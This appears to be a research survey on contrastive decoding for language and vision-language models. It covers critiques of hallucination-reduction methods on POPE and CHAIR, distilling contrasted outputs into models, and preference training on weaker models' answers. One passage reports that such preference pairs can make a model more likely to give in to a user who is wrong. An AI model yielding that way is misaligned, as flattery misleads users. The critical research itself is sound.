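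*Instruction contrastive decoding* (ICD) spoils the instruction rather than the image. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding*, added a prefix such as "You are a confused object detector" to the request. The prefix made the model invent more objects, especially ones that often appear together in photographs, such as a person and a dining table. Prefixes meant to make the model more confident also increased hallucination, but by less.

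*Self-introspective decoding* (SID) hides the useful parts of the picture from the weak copy. Huo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Introspective Decoding*, criticize noise and misleading prefixes for producing general uncertainty instead of specific false objects. A vision-language model turns a picture into a few hundred image tokens. After the first few layers, SID measures how much attention each token gets and passes only the least attended ones to the remaining layers. If the question is about a cup in the foreground, the weak copy mostly receives the background. SID takes less compute than a full second pass because the later layers process fewer tokens.

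The three methods rest on the same claim, that the weak copy hallucinates more than the original, so subtracting its predictions removes hallucination.

### How POPE and CHAIR count hallucinations

POPE, the main test of that claim, consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The object is present for half of the questions. The absent objects are arbitrary in the *random* setting and common ones in the *popular* setting. The *adversarial* setting is the hardest because its absent objects usually appear alongside those in the image. The images come from three collections, COCO, A-OKVQA and GQA, with 3,000 questions for each collection and setting.

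CHAIR tests captions instead, by comparing the objects a caption mentions with a list of the objects in the picture. CHAIR-S is the percentage of captions with at least one hallucinated object, and CHAIR-I is the percentage of object mentions that are hallucinated. The metric covers only 80 kinds of object.

The first gains on POPE were measured against baselines in which the model drew its answers at random according to their probabilities. On random COCO questions, Leng and colleagues raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 from 83.3 to 87.7 per cent, and Wang and colleagues raised that of InstructBLIP, another vision-language model, from 80.7 to 86.4. Random sampling makes little sense for a yes-or-no question, where greedy decoding is the natural choice. In a supplementary test by Leng and colleagues, greedy decoding without subtraction already scored 87.1, and adding VCD raised this to 88.5.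 Precision, the share of "Yes" answers that were right, fell from 97.3 to 91.8 per cent.

### The noisy copy mostly says "No"

In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) examined where the remaining gain comes from. They ran the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding and recorded how often it answered "Yes", both with VCD and when given only the noisy picture. The table gives percentages. Its last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and "Yes" rate, which is possible because half of the questions are about objects that are present.

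| Questions and method | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Present objects missed | Absent objects hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO random, model alone | 87.1 | 39.2 | 23.7 | 2.1 |
| COCO random, noisy copy alone | 76.7 | 28.2 | 45.1 | 1.5 |
| COCO random, VCD | 88.6 | 46.4 | 15.0 | 7.8 |
| GQA adversarial, model alone | 80.9 | 54.0 | 15.1 | 23.1 |
| GQA adversarial, noisy copy alone | 71.5 | 41.3 | 37.2 | 19.8 |
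| GQA adversarial, VCD | 78.0 | 63.3 | 8.7 | 35.3 |

The noisy copy is less accurate than the original, but it hallucinates slightly less. Its extra errors are objects it misses. Leng and colleagues had also found that POPE accuracy falls as noise increases, and took this as a sign of more hallucination. But lower accuracy doesn't show that hallucination increased, because accuracy counts a missed object and an invented one equally.

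Subtracting a copy that leans towards "No" pushes the result towards "Yes". Let *m* be the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", so the model answers "Yes" when *m* is positive. Suppose *m* is −0.5 for the clean picture and −2 for the noisy one. At a strength of 1, the subtraction adds the difference of 1.5 to the clean value, which gives +1 and changes the answer from "No" to "Yes". This happens whenever noise lowers *m* enough, whether or not the object is there.

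VCD makes the model answer "Yes" more often, so its effect on accuracy depends on the model's original bias. On the random COCO questions, the model said "Yes" too rarely, and VCD turned many missed objects into correct answers. On the adversarial GQA questions, the model already said "Yes" too often, and VCD lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. VCD increased hallucination in both cases.

Yin and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a picture of fruit. LLaVA wrongly counts four uncut fruits in the clean image. As noise increases, its count falls to three, then two, then zero, because it can no longer detect the fruits. With VCD, it still answers four. The model's original mistake was misjudging which fruits were uncut, and adding noise doesn't strengthen that mistake.

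SID's weak copy also leans towards "No" on the GQA questions, answering "Yes" to 43.1 per cent of them against 54.0 for the original. The paper's COCO figures contain an error, because they give the weak copy an accuracy of 79.0 per cent, but a copy that answers "Yes" to 23.6 per cent of a balanced set can't score more than 73.6.

### Sham methods with the same gains

If a push towards "Yes" explains the improvement, any other push towards "Yes" should produce it too. Yin and colleagues built two sham methods that are not designed to reduce hallucination. One adds a request to answer "Yes" if possible. The other changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are close. The table shows accuracy for the same LLaVA model.

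| Method | COCO random | COCO adversarial | GQA random | GQA adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1 | 83.6 | 89.4 | 80.9 |
| VCD | 88.6 | 81.9 | 88.0 | 78.0 |
| SID | 87.9 | 82.3 | 88.8 | 79.9 |
| Sham: request for "Yes" | 87.6 | 83.7 | 89.4 | 80.5 |
| Sham: close calls become "Yes" | 89.6 | 83.6 | 89.4 | 76.4 |

The second sham method beats VCD where VCD helps, and both do badly on the adversarial GQA questions. Averaged over the three COCO settings, VCD scores 85.6 per cent, barely above greedy decoding at 85.5 per cent.

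These results show that a higher POPE score is poor evidence that a model hallucinates less. They don't rule out that the subtraction also carries some useful information about the picture, which the push towards answering "Yes" might hide.

### What the constraint does to sampling

The larger gains in the original papers came from comparisons with random sampling, where the plausibility constraint also matters. In an example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA is asked about a cell phone that isn't there and gives "No" a probability of 91.2 per cent and "Yes" 8.8 per cent, so ordinary sampling hallucinates the phone about once in eleven attempts. At the usual setting of 0.1, the constraint removes every answer less than a tenth as likely as the top one, which here means anything below 9.12 per cent. The model then always says "No", even without a weak copy. When the two answers are closer in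 probability, the constraint keeps both, so at this setting it moves sampling only part of the way towards greedy decoding.

Yin and colleagues then applied the constraint to ordinary sampling, without subtraction. On the adversarial GQA questions, this raised LLaVA's accuracy from 75.1 to 76.3 per cent, compared with 76.4 for VCD and 76.3 for SID. On COCO and A-OKVQA, the constraint alone gave the same accuracy as ICD in all six settings, so ICD's misleading instruction must have changed few answers, if any. VCD was more accurate than the constraint on the random COCO questions, at 87.8 per cent against 85.4, but it also raised the share of "Yes" answers from 39.8 to 46.4 per cent.

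Huo and colleagues had run the opposite test, keeping the subtraction and removing the constraint. On adversarial COCO questions, ordinary sampling scored 78.7. Without the constraint, VCD fell from 80.9 to 76.2 and ICD from 79.1 to 75.4, both below ordinary sampling. SID fell only from 82.6 to 82.2.

That makes SID the most promising of the three. Huo and colleagues also report a gain with greedy decoding, from 79.3 to 83.3, but Yin and colleagues found a loss on the same kind of questions, from 83.6 to 82.3. The two greedy baselines differ by more than the reported gain, so the set-ups must differ in some other way, and the result is hard to rely on.

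### Looking for the correction inside the model

A method that corrects hallucinations has to treat a false "Yes" differently from a true one. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) checked whether the three methods do this, using 9,000 COCO questions from POPE and the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5.

They applied the final output step to every layer of the original model and of each weak copy, as early exit does, and measured how strongly each layer favoured "Yes" over "No". The difference between the original and a weak copy is the push that subtraction adds. They then took only the model's "Yes" answers, about 260 hallucinations and 3,453 correct answers, and tested whether the push distinguished the hallucinations from the correct answers.

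The main measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination receives a stronger push away from "Yes" than a randomly chosen correct answer. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The pushes in the table are differences in logits at the output layer, and positive numbers favour "Yes".

| | VCD | ICD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.523 | 0.639 | 0.691 |
| Average push on hallucinations | +3.32 | −0.17 | +1.61 |
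| Average push on correct answers | +3.60 | −0.06 | +3.11 |
| Hallucinations pushed further towards "Yes" | 96.5% | 25.7% | 79.7% |

VCD has an AUC statistically indistinguishable from chance. It pushes nearly every hallucination in the wrong direction, so increasing its strength would make this worse. ICD usually pushes hallucinations in the right direction, but its push of 0.17 will rarely reverse an answer, because the typical gap between "Yes" and "No" in these answers is 3.16, which makes "Yes" about 24 times as likely as "No".

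SID separates correct answers from hallucinations somewhat, because it pushes correct answers harder, but it still moves most hallucinations towards "Yes". Whether an answer is a hallucination explains less than 3 per cent of the variation in how hard SID or ICD pushes it at any layer, and less than 1 per cent for VCD.

An AUC near 0.5 could also mean the test is too insensitive to detect a real effect. To check this, Bendre and colleagues built an artificial push, or "oracle", that opposes "Yes" when the model's internal activity suggests the object is absent. The test gave it an AUC of about 0.89. They then mixed increasing amounts of selective push into each method's own push until the test detected it. The amount needed was 1/24 of the method's average push for VCD, about 1/18 for SID and about 1/9 for ICD. The test would therefore have detected a real correction close to the size of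 these pushes.

Another control replaced the subtraction with a constant added to the score for "Yes" on every question, regardless of the picture. The best constant, 0.84, gave an accuracy of 86.9 per cent, compared with 85.5 for greedy decoding, 85.0 for both VCD and ICD, and 85.9 for SID. This comparison slightly favours the constant, since Bendre and colleagues chose it using the same questions.

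A stricter version used each method's own average push as the constant. Accuracy rose from 85.0 to 86.5 for VCD and from 85.9 to 86.4 for SID, and fell by 0.1 points for ICD. Averaging should have clearly lowered accuracy if the push contained useful information about individual pictures.

### Why the useful signal cancels

The model has the information a correction would need. Bendre and colleagues trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier applied to a network's internal activity, to tell whether the object was in the picture. It did so with an AUC of 0.96 from layer 8 of 32.

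The weak copies have much of the same information as the original model. At the output layer, the probe reached 0.94 for ICD's copy, 0.80 for SID's and 0.78 for VCD's. Subtraction removes any evidence the two passes share. If seeing a chair adds 2 to the "Yes" side in both passes, subtracting one from the other cancels that 2.

This explanation fits ICD best because its weak copy receives the whole image. The copies in VCD and SID have lost some of the evidence, so part of it should remain after the subtraction, which may explain SID's AUC of 0.69. In VCD, the noise also makes the model less likely to answer "Yes" in general, and this larger effect seems to outweigh the remaining evidence.

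The noisy copy also doesn't exaggerate the original's hallucinations the way a small language model exaggerates repetition, so subtracting its answer removes few of them.

### Captions and random noise

Captions have no "Yes" bias, so they test the methods differently. Bendre and colleagues had three models describe 500 COCO pictures. The table shows CHAIR-S, where lower is better.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
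|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding did best on all three models. On the two newer models, sampling with only the constraint produced fewer captions with hallucinations than either subtraction method, even though both also use the constraint. Subtraction doesn't help greedy decoding either. Yin and colleagues found it raised CHAIR-S from 21.6 to 25.4 with VCD and to 24.9 with SID.

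A weakness of CHAIR-S is that a caption that mentions more objects has more chances to get one wrong. *CONCOR* demonstrates this by inserting a passage full of descriptive words, but no new objects, into half-finished captions. The share of continuations with a hallucination rose from 20.0 to 31.7 per cent, while the share of object mentions that were hallucinated, which is what CHAIR-I measures, hardly changed. But greedy decoding also had the lowest CHAIR-I on all three of Bendre and colleagues' models, so its lead doesn't depend on this weakness.

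Bendre and colleagues also replaced the subtraction with random noise that had the same average and spread, and kept the constraint. On LLaVA, VCD's adjustment did worse than the noise, with a CHAIR-S of 57.2 compared with 51.4. For SID the two scores were nearly equal, at 51.8 and 51.5.

SID on LLaVA did show one sign of the intended behaviour. Among the ten most probable tokens at each step, it raised 59 per cent of the tokens for real objects and lowered 61 per cent of those for hallucinated ones. None of the other eight combinations of model and method showed this pattern clearly.

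### A test without "Yes" and "No"

*CONCOR* removes the "Yes" bias by asking which of five objects is in a picture, and measures whether the subtraction raises the true object's logit relative to the false ones. VCD also fails this test. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, it raised the true object's relative logit in only 41.6 per cent of questions, and accuracy fell from 71.1 to 69.2 per cent.

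The other methods did better. With ICD, the model favoured the true object in 93.6 per cent of questions and accuracy rose to 77.5 per cent. With SID, the figures were 74.7 and 81.5 per cent. With AvisC, a related method whose weak copy keeps only the image tokens that receive unusually *high* attention, they were 98.3 and 83.1 per cent. On the 13-billion-parameter InstructBLIP, however, ICD favoured the true object in only 5.6 per cent of questions, even though Wang and colleagues had developed the method on models of that design.

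These gains are weaker evidence than they look, because every accuracy in this test comes from random sampling. Suppose a weak copy gives all five objects the same logit. At a strength of 1, the subtraction doubles the gaps between the original's logits without changing their order, so sampling picks the top answer more often and accuracy improves. The true object also appears to increase its lead wherever the model already ranked it first. Greedy decoding would pick the same top answers without a weak copy, but *CONCOR* doesn't report it as a baseline.

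Simple sharpening can't explain everything, since it wouldn't have made SID's accuracy fall to 77.2 when the subtraction was three times as strong. But the test can't show how much of the improvement is real correction.

On POPE, AvisC found 76.0 per cent of the objects that were present, compared with 74.4 for ordinary sampling, and hallucinated 7.0 per cent of the absent ones, compared with 8.1. A push towards "Yes" can't produce both improvements, but greedy decoding can. In Bendre and colleagues' experiment with the same model and COCO questions, greedy decoding found 76.7 per cent of the present objects and hallucinated 5.7 per cent of the absent ones. AvisC did not reduce hallucination in captions, though SID and ICD did better there than ordinary sampling.

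None of these contrastive methods has yet beaten all three controls: greedy decoding, a constant shift and random noise. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) does not use a weak copy and reports a less biased share of "Yes" answers, which addresses one of the problems.

The evidence against subtraction is also limited. The layer-by-layer analysis covers one 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 and one benchmark, and no model in these experiments has more than 13 billion parameters. A larger model might respond differently to a spoiled image, and a better-chosen handicap might exaggerate hallucinations in the way VCD was meant to.

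## Can the result of the subtraction be trained into a model?

Yes, and the trained model then runs without the weakened copy and uses no more compute than usual. The subtraction gives every possible next token a probability. Researchers can sample text from those probabilities and train a model on it, or train a model to match the probabilities. In the experiments so far, this usually works better than training on the same amount of ordinary output from the same model. But part of the gain comes from style and answer format, and the trained model can pick up side effects of the subtraction.

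### A corpus written by subtraction

*Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) describes the most direct version. The researchers trained models with about 100 million parameters on about 100 million words of books, simple Wikipedia articles, film subtitles and children's stories. The strong model was the best checkpoint from ten training runs, saved at step 2,500. The most successful weak copy was a checkpoint from step 500. The researchers took the first 20 tokens of passages that neither model had seen and sampled continuations, choosing each token in proportion to its strong-to-weak ratio, within the plausibility constraint. They generated about 100 million tokens this way, then trained new models from scratch on a mixture of 70 per cent original and 30 per cent synthetic text.

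Two controls used equally large synthetic corpora. One came from ordinary sampling, and the other from sampling with the constraint but no subtraction.

| Training text | Perplexity (lower is better) | Grammar | Entity tracking | World knowledge | Word formation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 24.5 | 71.0 | 27.8 | 53.2 | 66.9 |
| With ordinary samples | 23.6 | 72.1 | 28.1 | 53.2 | 64.7 |
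| With constraint only | 24.3 | 71.7 | 25.5 | 53.0 | 66.7 |
| With subtraction | 23.7 | 71.7 | 30.4 | 53.8 | 70.6 |

Ordinary samples gave the best perplexity and grammar scores. Every model trains on the original text more than ten times, so any new text may help by adding variety. The subtraction did better on the other three tests, and the researchers conclude that it mainly helps with reasoning.

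The evidence is strongest for entity tracking, which tests whether a model can follow things as their state changes. Scores stayed above those for ordinary samples with shares of contrasted samples from 20 to 90 per cent. The gain in word formation looks more like chance. At shares of 20 and 40 per cent, the scores were 66.4 and 66.5, slightly below those for the original text alone.

The choice of weak copy also matters. The researchers tried thirteen, including smaller models and copies with dropout, and only six beat ordinary sampling on average, one of them by a hundredth of a point. With very light dropout, the entity tracking score fell to 22.6. A copy that makes almost the same predictions as the strong model gives every permitted token a ratio near 1, so sampling chooses among those tokens almost evenly, whatever probabilities the strong model gave them. That probably explains the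 drop, and if so, the new models learned an error introduced by the subtraction.

Too much contrasted text also did harm, since at 90 per cent perplexity rose to 30.0 and the grammar score fell to 66.5. There was no ordinary corpus at that share for comparison, so the harm may come from synthetic text in general. Nobody checked whether the generated text was factually accurate.

### A model after post-training minus the same model before it

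Post-training turns a model that continues text into an assistant that answers requests. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* introduces CoDIT, which uses the post-trained model as the strong model and its pre-trained version as the weak copy. The researchers argue that both versions share the knowledge from pre-training, so subtraction cancels that knowledge and leaves the ability to follow instructions. They also argue that the knowledge is only noise in the training data, because a student can't acquire it by imitating a teacher's answers.

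A derivation supports part of this argument. Let θ stand for a model's weights and Δθ for the change that post-training made to them. If the change is small, the contrastive score of a token *v* is approximately

$$
\log P(v;\theta_{\text{post}}) - \log P(v;\theta_{\text{pre}}) \approx \Delta\theta^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta \log P(v;\theta_{\text{pre}})
$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in which moving the weights makes *v* more likely. The subtraction therefore favours tokens whose gradient points the same way as post-training, and training on those tokens should reproduce some of post-training's effect. The researchers tested this on Olmo-3, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Training on contrasted answers gave 0.149, modestly higher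 than the 0.132 for ordinary answers.

In the main experiment, three post-trained models answered 250,333 instructions from real chat logs, and the researchers fine-tuned three pre-trained models on the answers. One control used ordinary answers to the same instructions. Another used the best of five ordinary answers, chosen by a judge model. The table gives averages over the nine pairs of teacher and student.

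| Test | Ordinary answers | Best of five | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench | 45.3 | 46.6 | 48.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate | 56.2 | 57.3 | 61.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 42.1 | 43.1 | 45.5 |
| MT-Bench | 73.7 | 73.3 | 74.5 |

Training on contrasted answers therefore improves the model more than training on the same number of ordinary answers. Contrasted answers took about three times as much compute to generate as ordinary ones, while choosing the best of five answers took ten times as much.

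However, a language model does the grading in all these tests. The researchers re-tested seven pairs on 300 WildBench questions, with GPT-5.5 as the grader instead of GPT-4o. The average gain was 1.1 points, compared with 3.8 for the same pairs on the full test, and two pairs gained almost nothing. Answer length explains part of the gain in at least one case. A Llama model trained on contrasted answers from Qwen3-8B had a higher win rate than one trained on ordinary answers (58.7 against 52.6 per cent), but a lower length-controlled win rate (44.1 against 47.9 per cent).

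A better teacher can matter more than the subtraction. Llama trained on ordinary answers from Olmo-3 scored 32.6 on WildBench when the teacher had only instruction tuning, and 48.0 when it also had reinforcement learning. Subtraction added 2.1 points in each case.

### Does the subtraction remove stored knowledge?

The CoDIT tests measure the quality of chat answers, so they don't show what happens to the model's knowledge. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) also tests knowledge and mathematics. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with DPO and subtracted the predictions it made before that training from those it made afterward. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on the resulting answers. The larger model's average on two chat benchmarks rose from 35.2 to 48.0, whereas training it on ordinary answers from the same small model raised the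 average only to 35.9.

Scores for knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, went from 71.8 to 72.1, and GSM8K, a mathematics test, went from 80.4 to 79.1. The larger model had learned to write answers that the judges preferred, without learning or forgetting much else. This fits the DPO loss, where the logarithm of *c*(*y*) is the same difference between a model after and before training, so subtracting the earlier version favours whatever the preference data rewarded.

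But the subtraction can also bring out stored facts if the later training supplied them. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) examined models fine-tuned on documents containing false facts about subjects such as cake baking and Roman concrete. They let each model continue a neutral opening such as "The" while subtracting the predictions of the version not trained on those documents. The resulting texts often reproduced exact names and numbers from the documents. For Qwen3-32B, the average recovery score was 1.8 out of 5 without subtraction and 4.4 with strong subtraction.

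Brzozowski and colleagues also found, without looking for it, that the texts kept mentioning Dr. Elena Rodriguez, an expert invented by the model that wrote the documents. She appeared in 0.5 per cent of the documents about cake baking, but in 49 per cent of the texts generated by subtraction for that subject.

So subtracting the earlier version isolates what later training added, which may include facts and accidental habits as well as instruction-following. Ordinary post-training is much broader than these documents, so the accidental habits it adds may be harder to spot. A student model trained on the contrasted answers could still learn those habits.

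### Training only where the models disagree

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LightReasoner*, skip the step of writing a contrasted text. The strong model writes the first 128 tokens of an ordinary solution to a school mathematics problem, and both models predict the next token at each position. The method keeps a position only if the predictions differ enough by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

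$$
D = \sum_a p_{\text{strong}}(a) \log \frac{p_{\text{strong}}(a)}{p_{\text{weak}}(a)} > 0.4
$$

About a fifth of the tokens pass this test. At each of those positions, the method applies the plausibility constraint with α at 0.2. It then turns the strong-to-weak ratios of the remaining tokens, the set *K*, into a target distribution *q*, and trains the strong model to match it:

$$
q(a) = \frac{p_{\text{strong}}(a)/p_{\text{weak}}(a)}{\sum_{b \in K} p_{\text{strong}}(b)/p_{\text{weak}}(b)}, \qquad
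\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{a \in K} q(a) \log p_\theta(a)
$$

Here *p*θ is the model in training, which starts out identical to the strong model, while *q* stays fixed. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, *q* would give Canberra 0.74, "the" 0.14 and Sydney 0.12. The method would skip this useful correction because the divergence is only 0.31. It would also skip the example where both models strongly favour the right answer and subtraction picks the wrong one, because the divergence is 0.08. The filter measures disagreement regardless of whether it favours the right answer.

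The weak copy was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small general-purpose model. The table shows average accuracy on seven tests, mostly in mathematics. The comparison method fine-tunes each model on its own solutions that reached the correct final answer.

| Strong model | Before training | Its own correct solutions | LightReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 42.4 | 50.1 | 54.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.3 | 53.3 | 55.9 |
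| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.0 | 54.5 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 67.7 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 73.2 | 73.6 | 72.7 |

LightReasoner needs no answer key and trains on about 16,000 token positions. For the first model, the whole process took half an hour on one graphics processor, compared with four hours for training on the model's own correct solutions. LightReasoner gave the two instruction-tuned models no real benefit.

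Wang and colleagues also used six of the tests to separate the effects of selection and subtraction in the first model. The average score was 41.2 before training. Training on the model's own output at the selected positions, without subtraction, raised it to 44.8, while the full method raised it to 54.0. Subtraction at every position gave 53.8, so nearly all of the gain came from the subtraction rather than from choosing the positions.

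LightReasoner's lead over training on the model's own correct solutions is less certain. That training averaged 50.6 on these six tests, 3.4 points below the full method. But LightReasoner's own average changed by 3.0 points when it used 64 tokens of each solution instead of 128, and by 1.3 points when it used 256, with no consistent trend.

### Better reasoning or a better answer format?

Each model in the main comparison received the prompt that suited it best. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this was a bare question before training and a request to reason step by step afterwards. Wang and colleagues published four examples in which the untrained model answers first and then explains, while the trained model works through the problem before answering. In one example, which asks how many sheep three places have together, the untrained model answers 200, then lists 20, 80 and 160, which add up to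 260.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had much of the skill that LightReasoner's training seemed to add. Its GSM8K score rose from 57.5 to 67.9 with the training, but *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) reports 91.6 for the original model when the prompt contains a few worked examples. On the harder MATH test, LightReasoner's 57.8 is slightly above the 55.4 that the original model reached with worked examples, so the prompt format may not explain all of the improvement.

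The weak copy's score also depends on the format. The gap that Wang and colleagues report implies that Qwen2.5-0.5B solves only about 4 per cent of GSM8K problems, yet *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives its score as 41.6 per cent. The contrast may therefore partly teach the strong model how to format a solution.

As in contrastive decoding, a more capable weak copy can make results worse. Using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the weak copy for the 7-billion-parameter maths model lowered the average on five tests from 63.9 to 60.9, while using Qwen2.5-0.5B raised it to 70.8.

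LightReasoner can also train a model on errors, because it never checks whether a step is correct. Wang and colleagues warn that when both models follow the same wrong reasoning, their predictions may still differ enough to pass the filter, so training would reinforce the mistake. They chose easy problems and short openings to reduce this risk, but did not measure how many wrong steps passed the filter.

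A harmless side effect is easier to see. In three of the four examples, the trained model begins by writing that it will use Python to check its calculations, then does them in ordinary text. The maths model presumably assigns that opening a higher probability than the general-purpose model does, so the subtraction would favour it even though it adds nothing to the solution.

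## Can a weaker model's answers, marked as rejected, improve a stronger model?

Training a model to reject a weaker model's answers can improve it, even when the answers it learns to prefer are no better than its own. In the cleanest test, the gain was less than half a point. Pairs of answers from two other models have given larger gains, and the developers of the open model families SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 have trained on such pairs. But later experiments showed that these pairs can work much worse than pairs ranked by a judge model. They can also make a model more likely to give in to a user who is wrong.

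A preference pair needs only two finished answers and a label marking which one is rejected, so the models can have different vocabularies, and the weaker one doesn't have to run during training. Methods that subtract the weaker model's predictions from the stronger model's need both models' probabilities for every token.

### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng and colleagues define a function μ(*x*, *y*) for the quality of an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, by whatever standard the developers care about. A pair has a positive *delta* if μ(*x*, *y_w*) > μ(*x*, *y_l*), which means that the chosen answer is better than the rejected one. Let *M* be the model to be improved. The *delta learning hypothesis* is that some natural pairs meet two conditions:

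1. The chosen answer is no better than *M* can already produce, so fine-tuning *M* to imitate it doesn't help and may do harm.
2. Training *M* to prefer the chosen answer to the rejected one makes *M* better than the chosen answer.

If both answers contain the same mistake, imitating the chosen answer would teach the model that mistake. DPO raises the mistake's probability in the chosen answer and lowers it in the rejected one, so the two effects should roughly cancel. The model then learns mainly from the differences between the answers.

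Geng and colleagues found a few positive deltas that did harm, which the hypothesis allows. They also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model.

### Weak answers that do harm when imitated

The first experiment used UltraFeedback, a public collection of preference pairs written by many language models. Geng and colleagues removed the answers of every model rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which model's answer is better. They then trained two Llama models on the remaining answers.

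In this experiment, imitation lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama's score by nearly 8 points, while DPO raised it by 0.6. Imitation lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO raised it from 57.8 to 59.0. The contrast was greatest on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares chat answers. Imitation lowered the larger model's score there from 24.9 to 8.9, while DPO raised it from 24.9 to 26.3.

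The weak models' answers came from UltraFeedback, where a strong language model had ranked them, so the training used the strong model's judgement of which answer was better. Some of the chosen answers may also have been better than Llama's own would have been, because a model with a lower overall rating can still write the better answer to a particular question.

### Preferring its own answers to its sibling's

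The next experiment avoided both problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and its 3-billion-parameter sibling each answered the same 50,000 prompts by greedy decoding. Geng and colleagues marked the larger model's answers as chosen and the smaller one's as rejected, without checking any of them, and trained the larger model on the pairs. Every chosen answer was therefore one that the larger model could already write.

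| Training | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| Imitating its own answers | 62.7 |
| Preferring its own answers to the sibling's | 64.3 |
| Preferring the sibling's answers to its own | 63.2 |

Of the experiments on language models here, this one comes closest to training a model against a weakened copy of itself. The gain is only 0.4 points. Seven of the eight scores rose, but half of the total increase came from IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions such as a word limit. That score rose from 78.2 to 80.0, or about ten of the test's 541 prompts. The score on BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by 1.3 points. Another training run could easily give a slightly different result.

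The reversed pairs are more informative than the size of the gain. They contain the same texts, so if DPO training or the prompts had produced the improvement, reversing the labels should have produced it too. Instead, the average fell below its starting point. The direction of the preference therefore seems to matter, though the two directions differ by only 1.1 points. The reversal doesn't show whether the gain came from favoring correct answers or some other habit of the larger model.

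### Pairs from two small models

Using two outside models produced much larger gains. Geng and colleagues started with Tülu 3, an openly published recipe for turning Llama 3.1 into an assistant. Tülu 3 has a pool of 22 models answer 271,000 prompts. GPT-4o scores the answers, and the highest-scoring answer to each prompt becomes the chosen one. The scoring alone cost about $10,000.

The simpler version kept the prompts and the student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but replaced everything else with two small models. The larger wrote every chosen answer and the smaller wrote every rejected one. Generating the data took about 6 per cent of the original computation when a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers.

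| Preference data | Average score of the chosen model | Student's average on 11 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | many models, some far larger | 63.0 |

The best simple dataset matched the original. About a third of its total gain came from AlpacaEval 2, but the two datasets score almost exactly the same even without that test. The same Qwen pair also raised a different student, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's own judged data.

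The Qwen data is only partly weak, however. Qwen 2.5 3B has a slightly higher average than the student, and on the MATH test it scores 63.1 against the student's 31.2. About 85 per cent of the student's total gain came from the seven tests on which Qwen 2.5 3B was already better. The chosen answers could have taught the student some mathematics directly, without extrapolation.

The pair with the lowest scores is better evidence for the hypothesis. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 11.4 points below the student on average and beat it only on MATH. On the nine tests where Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored lower, training the student to prefer that model's answers to those of the 0.5-billion-parameter model still raised the student's score by an average of 1.7 points.

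The Llama pair allows a direct comparison between preference training and imitation. On GSM8K, the test of school word problems, the student scored 76.0 before training and Llama 3.2 3B scored 75.7. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, report that imitating the 3B model's answers lowered the student's score to 70.3, and imitating the 1B model's answers lowered it to 46.4. Training the student to prefer the 3B model's answers to the 1B model's raised its score to 81.5, well above both models that wrote the answers.

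### How large does the gap need to be?

Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 10,000 answers from each model on a scale of 1 to 5, and the delta for each pairing was the difference between the two models' average scores. The student improved more as the delta grew, until the delta reached about 0.55 points and the gains levelled off. Tülu 3's original data followed the same trend.

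The quality of the chosen answers mattered less. Pairs whose chosen answers came from Qwen 2.5 1.5B gave smaller gains than their delta would predict, probably because that model is much worse than the student. Once the chosen answers were about as good as the student's own, improving them further made little difference.

Imitation, by contrast, helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than the student, and stronger models helped more. Even so, training the student to prefer the 3-billion-parameter model's answers to weaker ones worked better than training it to imitate the 72-billion-parameter model. The student had already been trained to imitate human writers and GPT-4o, so it may have had less to gain from more imitation.

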